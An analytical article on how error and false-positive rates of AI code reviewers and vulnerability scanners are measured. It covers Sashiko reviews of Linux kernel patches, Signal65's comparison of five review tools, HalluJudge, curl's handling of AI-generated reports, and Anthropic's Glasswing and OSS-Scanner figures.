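In a second test, Heelan ran o3 100 times on about 12,000 lines of ksmbd. It found the known flaw only once, and Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. But one report described a different use-after-free, in the logoff code, that Heelan had not known about and that became CVE-2025-37899. A program that checked the reports only against the known flaw would have counted that report as a false positive.

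*When Does a Second Model Help?* counts any finding that matches none of the planted errors as a false positive, even if it correctly identifies a defect that was already there. The paper discloses this, but its precision figures are still likely to be too low if the original material had defects.

Lists taken from old review comments can be very incomplete. *AACR-Bench* started with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests. Software engineers then checked comments that six models had generated for the same pull requests, and the list grew to 1,505 issues. Under the old list, a report of any of the 1,114 additional issues would have counted as a false positive. The new list is also biased, because the models that the benchmark scores are five of the six that helped to build it. A different model may find real faults that all six missed, and these would still count as false positives.

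The false-positive rate also depends on which faults the reference list covers. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 findings from reviews of memory-management patches and found that about 9% concerned problems that predated the patch. It didn't assess whether the findings were correct. An evaluation that lists only the faults a patch introduces would count all of these as false positives, even any that were correct.

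*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports two rates because each of its 174 pull requests has one known defect and may have others that nobody has labelled. The first is the share of pull requests in which at least one comment identifies the known defect. The second is the share of all comments that are useful, including valid suggestions about something else. The second rate doesn't penalise a reviewer for finding an unlabelled defect, but an LLM judges which comments are useful, so its mistakes affect the result.

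### Why a code change doesn't prove the comment right

Evaluators can also count a comment as correct if a developer changed the code in response to it. This takes little work and reflects the project's own standards, but developers sometimes change code just to stop further review comments.

In November 2026, Phillip Lougher, who maintains the Squashfs file system in the Linux kernel, submitted a set of 23 patches. When another developer objected to their use of 16-bit variables, Lougher replied that the patches were there to silence "woefully stupid AI". He explained that the AI reviewer treats a 32-bit value as possibly large enough to overflow, and flags it. An evaluation that judged findings only by whether the code changed would count such warnings as correct. Not all of the reports were baseless. By Lougher's account, four of the patches directly fix issues that AI reported, and many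 others come with scripts that demonstrate faults in the existing code.

In another LWN comment, *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) warns that a convincing but false finding might also lead a developer to introduce a new bug. Paf considers this overblown, having never seen Sashiko insist on a fix and be wrong. Neither offers data, but an evaluation that counts every change as an improvement would miss any such bugs.

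A developer may also ignore a correct finding. Gushchin, quoted in another reply by Stoakes, observed that many of the issues Sashiko raises are real but not worth the developers' time, and that people disagree about which ones. Developers' reactions therefore measure whether a comment was useful to them at the time, not whether it was true.

### Selection, training data and small samples

Even if every verdict is correct, the rate can be misleading when reviewers check only some of the findings. The security firms reviewed about 17% of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard, and the company prioritizes those of critical and high severity. Overall precision would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false and 99% if every one were real. Both extremes are implausible, but the 94.2% figure alone isn't enough to determine where the true precision lies between them.

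In an earlier count, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, Mythos had reported 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Anthropic and the firms had assessed 1,752 of those severe findings and judged more than 90% valid. That rate covers only severe findings, and the less severe ones could be more or less reliable. A memory error that crashes the program is relatively easy to confirm, which would raise the valid share of the severe group. But if the model exaggerates severity, that group will also include its most overstated claims.

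A model may also have seen the answers in its training data, because vulnerability advisories, patches and benchmark solutions are public. This can raise its recall on known flaws, and it can lower its false-positive rate if the model recognises a correct solution. The Python problems in Farrag's study come from collections that have been public since 2021 or earlier. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using faults disclosed after the model's training data ends. Finding a previously unknown flaw, such as the one in ksmbd's logoff code, is even better evidence that the model didn't just remember the answer. However, nobody knows how many unknown flaws a program contains, so evaluators can't calculate recall from such discoveries.

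Precision estimates from small samples are very uncertain. The curl project accepted one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos, a precision of 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If the true precision were 72%, a sample of five would contain at most one correct finding about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.5%, the sample would contain at least one about equally often. The later OSS-Scanner results, with 5 of 45 findings accepted, give a narrower interval of about 4% to 24%.

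These intervals assume that findings are independent, but findings from a single project are not, because they share the same code and threat model. The curl results are therefore even weaker evidence about other projects. *CR-Bench-v2* accounts for a similar problem by keeping all the comments on a pull request together when it calculates its intervals.

Comparing models requires even larger samples. In Heelan's first test, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3. Heelan describes this as a two- to threefold improvement. If the two models were equally likely to find the flaw, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

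### Questions to ask of a published rate

- Is it a share of sound code, findings, reviews or runs, and did the evaluators merge duplicates?
- How common were faults in the test code compared with the code that the tool will review in practice?
- Who decided which findings were correct, and did they count ordinary bugs and issues outside the threat model?
- What happened to correct findings that were not on the answer list?
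- How many findings did nobody check, and how did the evaluators choose the ones that they did?
- Could the model have seen the code, the flaw or the fix in training?
- How many findings does the rate cover, from how many projects, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- What was the recall at the same settings? A reviewer that never reports anything has no false positives.

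## Measured error rates of pull-request reviewers

Estimates from 2026 of the share of pull-request reviewers' comments that are correct range from about 10% to 96%. Some of this range reflects real differences between tools. But estimates for the same tool also differ widely, because they relied on different judges and different definitions of an error.

### Early tests

*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-house tool that gave small open models, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, the changed lines of a Java program and the method around them. Eight experienced developers assessed the models' reviews of 10 methods, and 6 of their remarks were positive, 8 neutral and 10 negative. The developers complained of wrong variable types and input parameters, and of reviews that were irrelevant or completely incorrect.

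Nine developers then used the tool for 15 days. When asked what was lacking in unsatisfactory reviews, two said the reviews were factually incorrect, four said they sometimes just explained the code, and three said they focused on irrelevant areas. These numbers count developers rather than comments, so they don't give an error rate. The researchers also planted bugs in 15 code snippets, and the model found bugs in all of them. But the bugs were fairly easy to spot, and a model that flags all code as buggy would have passed too.

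Another test from 2025 did measure errors on correct code. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed 492 code blocks and made wrong suggestions on up to 24.8% of the correct ones. This is close to a strict false-positive rate, which few later studies report. Both models are now several generations old.

### Five commercial tools on the same code

Lewis (2026), *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools*, published in March 2026 by the analyst firm Signal65, compares five commercial review tools. The test set was 60 pull requests that had each introduced a bug, ten from each of six open-source projects in different programming languages. For each one, Signal65 restored the project to its state just before the bug and opened the pull request again. Every tool reviewed all 60 with its default settings, and Signal65's analysts graded the comments by hand.

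| Tool | Correct findings | Of these, critical | Rejected findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor BugBot | 71 | 18 | 3 | 95.95% |
| CodeRabbit | 93 | 25 | 4 | 95.88% |
| Greptile | 38 | 9 | 6 | 86.36% |
| Qodo Merge | 129 | 22 | 30 | 81.13% |
| GitHub Copilot | 74 | 8 | 41 | 64.35% |

The text of the report doesn't state who paid for it. The cover presents it as a partnership, and the disclosures state that Signal65 provides research and consulting to companies mentioned in the report. The report names CodeRabbit the clear leader and has a section on that product's other features, so readers should treat it as cautiously as a vendor's own figures.

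The gap in precision between Copilot and the two most precise tools is far too large to be chance, but the order of those two is not meaningful because a different verdict on a single BugBot finding would reverse it. Precision alone is a poor way to rank reviewers. Qodo Merge had by far the most correct findings, and many teams would accept its 30 rejected findings, which amount to one for every two pull requests. However, 55 of its 129 correct findings were minor, as were 53 of Copilot's 74.

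Two of the scoring rules probably favoured CodeRabbit. The analysts marked a finding as incorrect if it was false or if it was a trivial suggestion that didn't meaningfully improve the code. They graded only comments attached to specific lines, which excluded the collapsed list of "nitpick comments" where CodeRabbit puts its most minor remarks. A trivial remark could therefore count against Copilot but not against CodeRabbit. If the analysts had graded the nitpicks, rejecting 18 across the 60 pull requests and accepting none, CodeRabbit's precision would have fallen below Qodo Merge's.

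The results also leave out recall. Each pull request was known to contain a bug, but the published counts combine those bugs with everything else the tools found. A tool could do well in the table and still miss many of the 60 bugs Signal65 had chosen.

### Figures from the tools' developers

GitHub runs ReviewBench, an open benchmark that measures both missed issues and precision. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes on software, retrieved the rankings on 11 October 2026, when they had 28 entries. The top entry was a version of GitHub's own product, "Copilot Code Review · Balanced", which found 26% of the confirmed issues with a precision of 87.8%.

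If both rates cover the same comments, a project with 100 such issues would get about 30 comments, 26 right and 4 wrong, and 74 issues would go unmentioned. Missed issues are a much bigger problem than false comments for the leading entry on this benchmark. GitHub runs the benchmark and sells the product that came first, so it has an interest in the result.

Other developers publish figures that are easy to mistake for accuracy rates, such as how often Anthropic's reviewer leaves substantive comments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's account of how its Claude Code team reviews code, about 90% of which Claude now writes. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, but neither fact shows how many of the comments were correct.

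### HalluJudge: checking comments against the change

RovoDev, Atlassian's LLM code reviewer, posts more than 40,000 comments a month, too many for people to check. Older automatic measures compare a comment's wording with a human's comment on the same change, so they penalise a reviewer for finding a different but equally real problem. HalluJudge instead uses a second LLM to test whether the diff supports the comment, so it doesn't need a human comment for reference.

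The judge receives the diff, the comment and a scoring guide. It returns a score from 0 to 4 and a short explanation that cites the code. A score of 0 means the diff supports every claim in the comment, and a score of 4 means the diff supports none of them or contradicts them. A comment counts as hallucinated if even one of its claims is unsupported.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer added Java code to log the length of a request header:

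```java
requestContext.getHeader(AUTH_HEADER).length()
```

The LLM reviewer assumed that `getHeader` returns an `Optional`, a Java wrapper for a value that may be missing, and suggested calling `isPresent()` on it. But the line calls `length()` on the returned value, and an `Optional` has no such method. `getHeader` therefore returns a plain string, which has no `isPresent()` method. The judge worked this out from the diff and gave the comment a 4. It also suggested that the reviewer may have confused `getHeader` with the method containing the line, which does return an `Optional`.

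Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared four strategies, which differ in how the prompt tells the judge to reason:

- Direct assessment gives the judge only the definition and the scoring guide.
- Few-shot assessment adds five examples, one for each score.
- Multi-step reasoning tells the judge to trace each claim to specific lines, decide whether they fully support it, look for contradictions, and consider whether the diff has enough context, before it gives a score.
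- Tree of thoughts has the judge look for evidence that the comment is grounded, then for evidence that it isn't. The judge also matches each claim to lines of the diff and considers which claims would need outside context. It then weighs the results against each other.

Researchers ran RovoDev with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 on 97 merged pull requests from 14 of Atlassian's internal projects, which produced 143 comments. Two people independently compared each comment with its diff, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled 32 comments (22%) as hallucinated. This may overstate RovoDev's error rate, because a true comment about code outside the diff may have been counted as hallucinated.

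The judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1, were:

| Strategy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Direct assessment | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot assessment | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The judge did slightly worse with examples and step-by-step instructions than with a plain request. Averaging the scores of all four strategies didn't help either, giving an F1 of 0.81 with Gemini 3.

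The best judge had a precision and a recall of 0.85, which would mean that it caught about 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 111 others. But catching 27 would give a recall of 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88, so the published figures may be averages over several runs or over both kinds of comment. The second possibility would matter because, if the average weights each kind by its size, a judge that never flagged anything would have a recall of 0.78, higher than any of the GPT-5.1 judges achieved.

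The paper's abstract reports an F1 score of 0.85 and an average cost of $0.009 per assessment, but these figures come from different strategies. The $0.009 is for direct assessment with Gemini 3, which scored 0.82. Tree of thoughts costs $0.005 more per assessment. For 40,000 comments a month, direct assessment would cost about $360 and tree of thoughts about $560, so cost is hardly an obstacle to either.

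The 67% agreement with developers' preferences is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers tested each judge on 557 comments that Atlassian's developers had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 370 of these (66%) had a thumbs-up. For direct assessment with Gemini 3, developers liked 69% of the comments that the judge passed, compared with 66% of all the comments. The judge passed 65% of the comments that developers liked, and the 67% is the average of the 69% and the 65%.

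A judge that passed every comment would score 66% on the first rate and 100% on the second, for an average of 83%. The reported rates imply that developers liked about 62% of the comments HalluJudge flagged, compared with 69% of those it passed. Used as a filter, HalluJudge would have removed about a third of the comments developers liked, and the share of liked comments among those remaining would have been only slightly higher.

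HalluJudge may still be good at detecting hallucinations, because developers may vote on more than whether a comment is accurate. They may give a thumbs-down to a true comment they consider petty, or a thumbs-up out of politeness. They may also like a correct remark about code outside the diff, which HalluJudge is supposed to flag. But the agreement figure can't show that the filter would improve reviews.

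### Sashiko: half the bugs, but how many false alarms?

The most public argument about false comments concerns Sashiko, an agent system that reviews Linux kernel patches. Google provides the computing power, and the Linux Foundation owns the project. Sashiko reviews patches in many stages. In one of the last, according to the project's documentation, it compares its concerns with the reasons it found for dismissing them and keeps only those that pass a check against the code. It then filters out false positives, estimates severity and writes an email in the usual style of the kernel's mailing lists.

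The announcement, Gushchin (2026), *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, describes the test on patches that later needed fixes. Gushchin took 1,000 recent issues that developers had tagged "Fixes:", a tag that names the earlier change a patch repairs. Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits the rise to better models, prompts and review stages. A perfect score is probably impossible, because some bugs, such as obscure build failures, are very hard to see by reading the code.

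This test doesn't cover false positives, which Gushchin called "much harder" to measure. Gushchin judged from manual checks that Sashiko is "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicks. The project's documentation puts the false positive rate well within 20%, based on limited manual review, and describes most false positives as a grey zone.

In the LWN dispute over these unmeasured false positives, Paf conceded to iabervon that Sashiko's tentative comments are of lower quality than its definite claims, though they often arise from code that is hard to read. Another LWN comment, *Everyone insane or what?* (pbonzini, 2026), reported that most colleagues consulted found the false-positive rate acceptable. pbonzini argued that human reviewers also raise false alarms, but people call them questions. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one recent set of pbonzini's patches, including a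 few small bugs.

Stoakes had been less impressed the day after the launch. He said that Sashiko "got quite a bit wrong" and produced a lot more noise than Claude did with an earlier set of review prompts by the kernel developer Chris Mason. Still, he planned to fix some bugs that it had found. Gushchin replied that Mason's prompts had initially leaned heavily towards avoiding false positives and so missed real issues, though he had no hard data on this. If he is right, much of the extra noise came from a lower threshold for reporting problems rather than a weaker understanding of kernel code.

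By May, two kernel maintainers had given almost opposite estimates of Sashiko's accuracy. In *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), Kozlowski objected to Sashiko adding a "Reviewed-by" tag, which is a formal statement that a reviewer considers a patch fit for the kernel, and put its false positives at roughly 80–90%. Guenter Roeck replied that roughly 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true positives, and that he trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews.

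Neither of them gave a count or defined a false positive. Gushchin had warned in March that only some parts of the kernel had good prompts, so both may be right about the reviews in their own mail. Kozlowski also complained of poor and misleading comments, and may have counted some true but useless ones as false positives. By then Kozlowski had stopped reading Sashiko's reviews, so that estimate wouldn't reflect any later improvement.

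The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, were more cautious and first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the patch authors and the maintainer. According to a message of 17 May in the same thread, this trial satisfied them that the false-positive rate was low enough. In another message, they complained that some comments concerned old problems unrelated to the patch, that some concerned faults nobody cares about, and that the suggested fixes were weaker than the findings. For example, one comment warned of a race condition in code that guesses which data a program will read next. The warning may well have been true, but a wrong guess there does little harm. None of the complaints was about a fault that Sashiko had invented.

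Comments on old problems are also unevenly spread. They make up only about 9% of Sashiko's findings on memory-management patches, and *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* reports that 81% of the reviews with findings contained no such comments. In the remaining 19%, they took up 28% of the text on average, and more than three-quarters in a few reviews. This unevenness may help explain why some developers find Sashiko much more of a burden than others do. Repetition does not seem to be the cause, because almost no finding appeared in more than one review.

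### Later figures for Sashiko

A figure from November 2026, 33%, lies between Gushchin's and Kozlowski's. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluation behind it, which found 16 incorrect reviews in 48 Sashiko review threads. With so few threads, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 48%. The rate is again per review, so the share of incorrect comments could be different.

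Wu and colleagues also report that maintainers confirmed 9.3% of the Sashiko reviews that contained only a written explanation. The other 90.7% were not necessarily false, because only 21.2% of Sashiko's review emails get any reply. Silence is normal on the kernel's mailing lists, where 55% of all patches got no response over the past year. If the 9.3% and the 21.2% cover the same emails, maintainers confirmed about 44% of the reviews they answered.

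The researchers attached a working proof of concept to the 49 of 100 reviews for which they could write one, and the confirmation rate for those reviews was 69.4%. Because a nonexistent bug can't be triggered, these reviews were already more likely to describe real bugs. The difference between 9.3% and 69.4% therefore reflects both the persuasive effect of a proof of concept and the removal of false or unprovable findings.

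### Separating the tools from the scoring

Three of the tools have more than one published error rate:

| Tool | Source | Judge | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Lin and colleagues | Developers who replied | A comment on something that was not a defect | 24% |
| CodeRabbit | Lewis | Signal65's analysts | A false or trivial comment on specific lines | 4% |
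| GitHub Copilot | Lewis | Signal65's analysts | A false or trivial comment on specific lines | 36% |
| GitHub Copilot | Foma, from ReviewBench | GitHub's benchmark | A comment that the benchmark rejects | 12% |
| Sashiko | Roeck, replying to Kozlowski | One maintainer | Not defined | 10–20% |
| Sashiko | Wu and colleagues, citing an evaluation | Not given | An incorrect review | 33% |
| Sashiko | Kozlowski | One maintainer | Not defined | 80–90% |

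CodeRabbit probably improved its product between the two studies, since the first covers comments from 2023 to 2025 and the second dates from March 2026. But other differences between the studies would also lower the second figure. Lin and colleagues included only comments that got a reply, and developers may be more likely to answer a comment they dispute. Signal65 left out nitpicks and chose pull requests known to contain a bug, which give a reviewer more chances to be right than ordinary changes do.

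The fall in Copilot's error rate from 36% to 12% within seven months is just as hard to interpret. The product may have changed, but the code, the settings and the rules for what counts as an error also changed. Roeck's and Kozlowski's estimates for Sashiko are for the same tool on the same day, so they must differ because of the patches each reviewer saw and how each judged the comments.

Comparisons within one study are better evidence about the tools. In Signal65's test, Copilot had ten times as many rejected findings as CodeRabbit on the same pull requests. The nitpick rule could explain part of this difference, but BugBot had even fewer rejected findings than CodeRabbit, and the report doesn't describe a similar exemption for BugBot. Sashiko's improvement from finding just over 30% of bugs to finding 53% also reflects changes to the tool, if the two tests used comparable bugs.

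A change in a tool's recall or precision may only mean that the tool has become more or less willing to comment. Sashiko's 53% recall is not directly comparable with the 26% for the top entry on ReviewBench, because the benchmark's issues may be harder to find than the kernel's and Sashiko's precision on its test is unknown. To show that one reviewer is better at telling real faults from false ones, an evaluation has to measure recall and precision on the same code, as ReviewBench does, and then compare the tools at similar recall or similar precision.

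## Measured error rates of vulnerability finders

A vulnerability report must meet a higher standard than a pull request comment, because the fault must be real and an attacker must be able to exploit it. The curl project has published enough of its verdicts to show how AI-assisted reports have fared against that standard since 2025.

### Reports to curl, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them. A report could take from hours to several days, and usually occupied several of the seven. Most reports did not identify a real security problem, and the team closed these quickly. It accepted only a small fraction. The invented HTTP/3 report had arrived that May.

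Junk reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, on 1 February 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog daniel.haxx.se, the share of reports that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15–16% by April. That is at least as high as in 2024, before AI changed the reports. The share describing ordinary bugs had also risen considerably.

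Closing the bounty probably doesn't explain most of the change, though it removed one reason to send in junk reports. In a Mastodon poll that he called unscientific, Stenberg asked whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from 27 of them said yes, including Django, Firefox, git and Wireshark. Still, curl's bounty can't have affected the reports Wireshark gets, while better models improve the reports that every project gets.

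The curl team's workload grew, while the confirmation rate only returned to its old level. In April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was more than double the rate of earlier years. If the confirmed share is the same as in 2024, the number of reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities has more than quadrupled. At six to eight reports a week, the team would confirm about one a week.

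In October 2026, Stenberg said that made-up reports to curl were practically gone. By then, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so its confirmation rate is now a rate for AI-assisted work. It doesn't measure any model's precision, because people chose which findings to submit and may have checked them first.

### Scans of curl's code

Scanning the whole project with one tool avoids this selection, provided the maintainers see everything the tool reports. In the Mythos scan of May 2026, the curl team accepted one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and rated it Low. The model itself had confirmed them. According to the methodology note that Stenberg reproduces, LLM subagents read the files in parallel, and the main session reinspected the source before recording a finding. Rereading the code may catch some mistakes, but it won't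 reveal that curl's documentation already describes the behaviour, as it did for three of the five.

The scan also produced about twenty bugs that the model did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. If all twenty were real, 22 of the 25 findings (88%) described a genuine fault. The model was much better at describing what curl's code does than at deciding which faults are vulnerabilities, though five vulnerability claims are too few for a precise comparison.

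Mythos also seems to have missed many of curl's vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security audits, reports that curl's next release, on 24 June, came with a record 18 CVEs. AISLE had found six of them and Mythos one. The scan's recall can't be calculated from these numbers, because curl may have fixed some of the other 17 flaws before the scan. But at least one of them was very likely in the code that Mythos read.

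On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026) gives the vendor's account of what followed in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Aisle ran its own system on curl, and the next day Stenberg posted a count of 29 reports from the company. Within days, the curl team had accepted six of Aisle's reports as vulnerabilities, all rated Low severity.

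These counts don't establish a precision of 6 out of 29, or 21%, because the team had not finished with the other reports. Fort presents the six as part of the 29 but dates three of them to 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had posted the count. Aisle may have announced some findings before filing them, or the six may come from a larger total. The comparison is better evidence about recall, because Stenberg had published the empty lists before Aisle's results existed.

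Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much worse bug found with the company's new OSS-Scanner, a use-after-free in curl's uploads over HTTP/2. According to daniel.haxx.se, the attack works roughly as follows. A malicious server pauses an upload, sends part of a response and then cancels the transfer. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the transfer's record. The application frees that record, and new data from the server is stored in the same memory while curl is cleaning up. curl then calls a function through a pointer in that memory. Because the server's data has overwritten this pointer, the server can choose what code runs.

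The attack depends on so many conditions that a crash is the most likely outcome. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it High rather than Critical, but it was still only curl's third High since 2021. The faulty code was probably already there in August, when Mythos and Codex Security reported no flaws, so an empty report from a strong model is weak evidence that a codebase is sound.

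In October, curl published an audit report covering about a year of Aisle's work. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. Aisle attributes 24 CVEs to a single audit and dates 18 of them to the release of 14 October. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 16 October, that release also had 24 CVEs in total. Stenberg calls the company's findings accurate but doesn't say how many curl rejected. Skilled people at Aisle also contributed to the findings, so even a complete count would describe the combined work of the company and its AI system.

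### Anthropic's disclosure programme

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has run since April 2026. About 50 partner organisations use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. Anthropic's figures for the open-source scans are this section's largest set of outside verdicts on a vulnerability finder's output.

The model first produces candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before any triage. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the issue, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Other findings go straight to the maintainers, in some cases at their request.

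The May counts below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and the first published version of the dashboard. The November counts come from the later version.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (rated high or critical by the model) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
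| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The rise from 90.6% to 94.2% is not good evidence that the models became more accurate, because the November rate also covers less severe findings, which may be easier to get right.

Mythos was wrong about severity more often than about validity. Reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 1,094 of the 1,752 findings (62.4%). They judged another 493 valid but less severe than Mythos had estimated, and 165 invalid. From these rates, Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings rated high or critical would deserve that rating. The projection assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

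The valid findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, because Anthropic relies on the firms' verdicts and learns only later which bugs the maintainers intend to fix. A maintainer estimating how many new vulnerabilities to expect would need a lower figure.

By November, 63% of the findings reported to maintainers had gone out without an outside check, so the 94.2% doesn't cover them. Anthropic notes on the dashboard that they may include false positives. The firms had by then confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic attributes the backlog to limited capacity, although duplicates must account for some of the difference.

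The backlog of unreviewed candidates is also growing. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated 8 October, Anthropic reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November there were several thousand more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews, so the share of candidates reviewed by a human fell from about a fifth to about a sixth.

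Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported findings by May and 12% by November. Unpatched findings may still be real. In May, the company wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

### OSS-Scanner and the meaning of "vulnerability"

To bypass the review queue, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner sends enrolled projects reports directly from the company's strongest models, without human review (*OSS Scanner*). Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

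*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of an early version of the service before its launch. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 findings in 48 projects, all rated high or critical. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid.

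curl enrolled at the end of October. On 5 November it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated Medium and 44 rated Low, along with 23 ordinary bugs that the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote about the results. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and lowered the Medium to Low. They judged 36 to be just bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining one was the finding that got the issue backwards.

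| Test | Judge | Described a real fault | Met the judge's criteria in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Penetration testers | 96 of 97 (99%) | 85 of 97 (88%) |
| On curl | curl's maintainers | 41 of 45 (91%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |

The scanner described a real fault about as often in both tests. The results in the last column differ greatly because the tests used different criteria. In the pre-launch check, the only genuine findings not counted were duplicates. In the curl test, even a genuine, previously unknown bug was not counted if the maintainers did not consider it a vulnerability.

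Different criteria are only part of the explanation, since the judges also saw different kinds of findings. The penetration testers assessed only findings that the scanner rated as serious, about two per project. Almost all the findings sent to curl had the lowest rating, where the difference between a minor vulnerability and an ordinary bug is smallest. If the testers had assessed 44 Low findings on curl, they might have rejected many of them too. curl has also had years of audits, so the easy and serious flaws are mostly gone.

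curl was raising its own bar at the time. The project had decided to classify more of the unlikely or far-fetched issues as plain bugs, which it might earlier have accepted as Low. In an October post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg explained why. AI models string together options and function calls that no real application is likely to use, or find failures that happen every time, so that any developer would notice them at once. Treating these as vulnerabilities makes work for everyone who ships curl without protecting any users. The policy accompanied new reporting rules, under which people file Low and Medium issues in public. Some of the 36 "just bugs" might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring, so the fall from 15–16% to 11% doesn't show that the scanner was worse than earlier reporters.

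Three bugs that curl fixed in June show how hard it can be to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Each involved a stray dot at the end of a host name. The first could make curl treat a numerical address as a name and so accept a wildcard certificate, which covers many names. The second involved two dots in a row and interfered with curl's record of which sites require encryption. The third let a server set a cookie for all of "co.uk.", which curl would later send to unrelated sites. Stenberg reports that only the cookie bug was classified as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-8924. A model, or a person from outside the project, could easily have classified all three the same way.

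The 11% figure understates how well OSS-Scanner did compared with other reports. Of its reports, 91% described a real fault, against roughly 60% of ordinary reports. The 60% combines Stenberg's average of about 43% for "just a bug" reports earlier in 2026 with the 15–16% that curl confirmed in the spring. These two averages may cover slightly different periods, but the gap is large. Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

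By the security firms' standard, which requires only a real bug, 91% of the curl findings were valid. That is close to the firms' 94.2%, so the results fit Anthropic's dashboard better than they first appear to. Four of the 45 findings were wrong about curl, but Stenberg describes none of them as based on invented code or an invented crash.

Anthropic acknowledges that OSS-Scanner's reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project trusts. Maintainers can reduce these errors by telling OSS-Scanner which inputs to treat as malicious and how to rate severity. The errors may matter little to a project that wants every bug report it can get. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports, including the raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. Stenberg was glad to get the bugs reported, but thought curl might reconsider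 taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

### VulnCheck's objections

VulnCheck's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's figures, comparing them with Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry in the ledger begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets people check later that nobody has altered the details.

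When Garrity examined it, nearly five months into Project Glasswing, the ledger had 2,736 entries:

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not known to be fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity doubts the 91.4% true-positive rate because withdrawn findings outnumber fixed ones, but Anthropic's definitions resolve much of that doubt. The company withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if the finding duplicates a known issue, or if somebody edits the details and the finding gets a new hash and a new entry. Some withdrawn entries are therefore valid findings listed elsewhere. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries were false, they would make up 9% of the ledger, about the share expected with a 91% true-positive rate.

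Garrity also pointed out that the dashboard's total of 421 patched findings was more than twice the ledger's 202 for the same date, and Anthropic's definitions don't explain that difference.

Later corrections for duplicates support Garrity's suspicion that the records needed more checking. At the time, the ledger marked only two findings as duplicates. In its November update, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had presumably received the same bug more than once. Anthropic also stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn.

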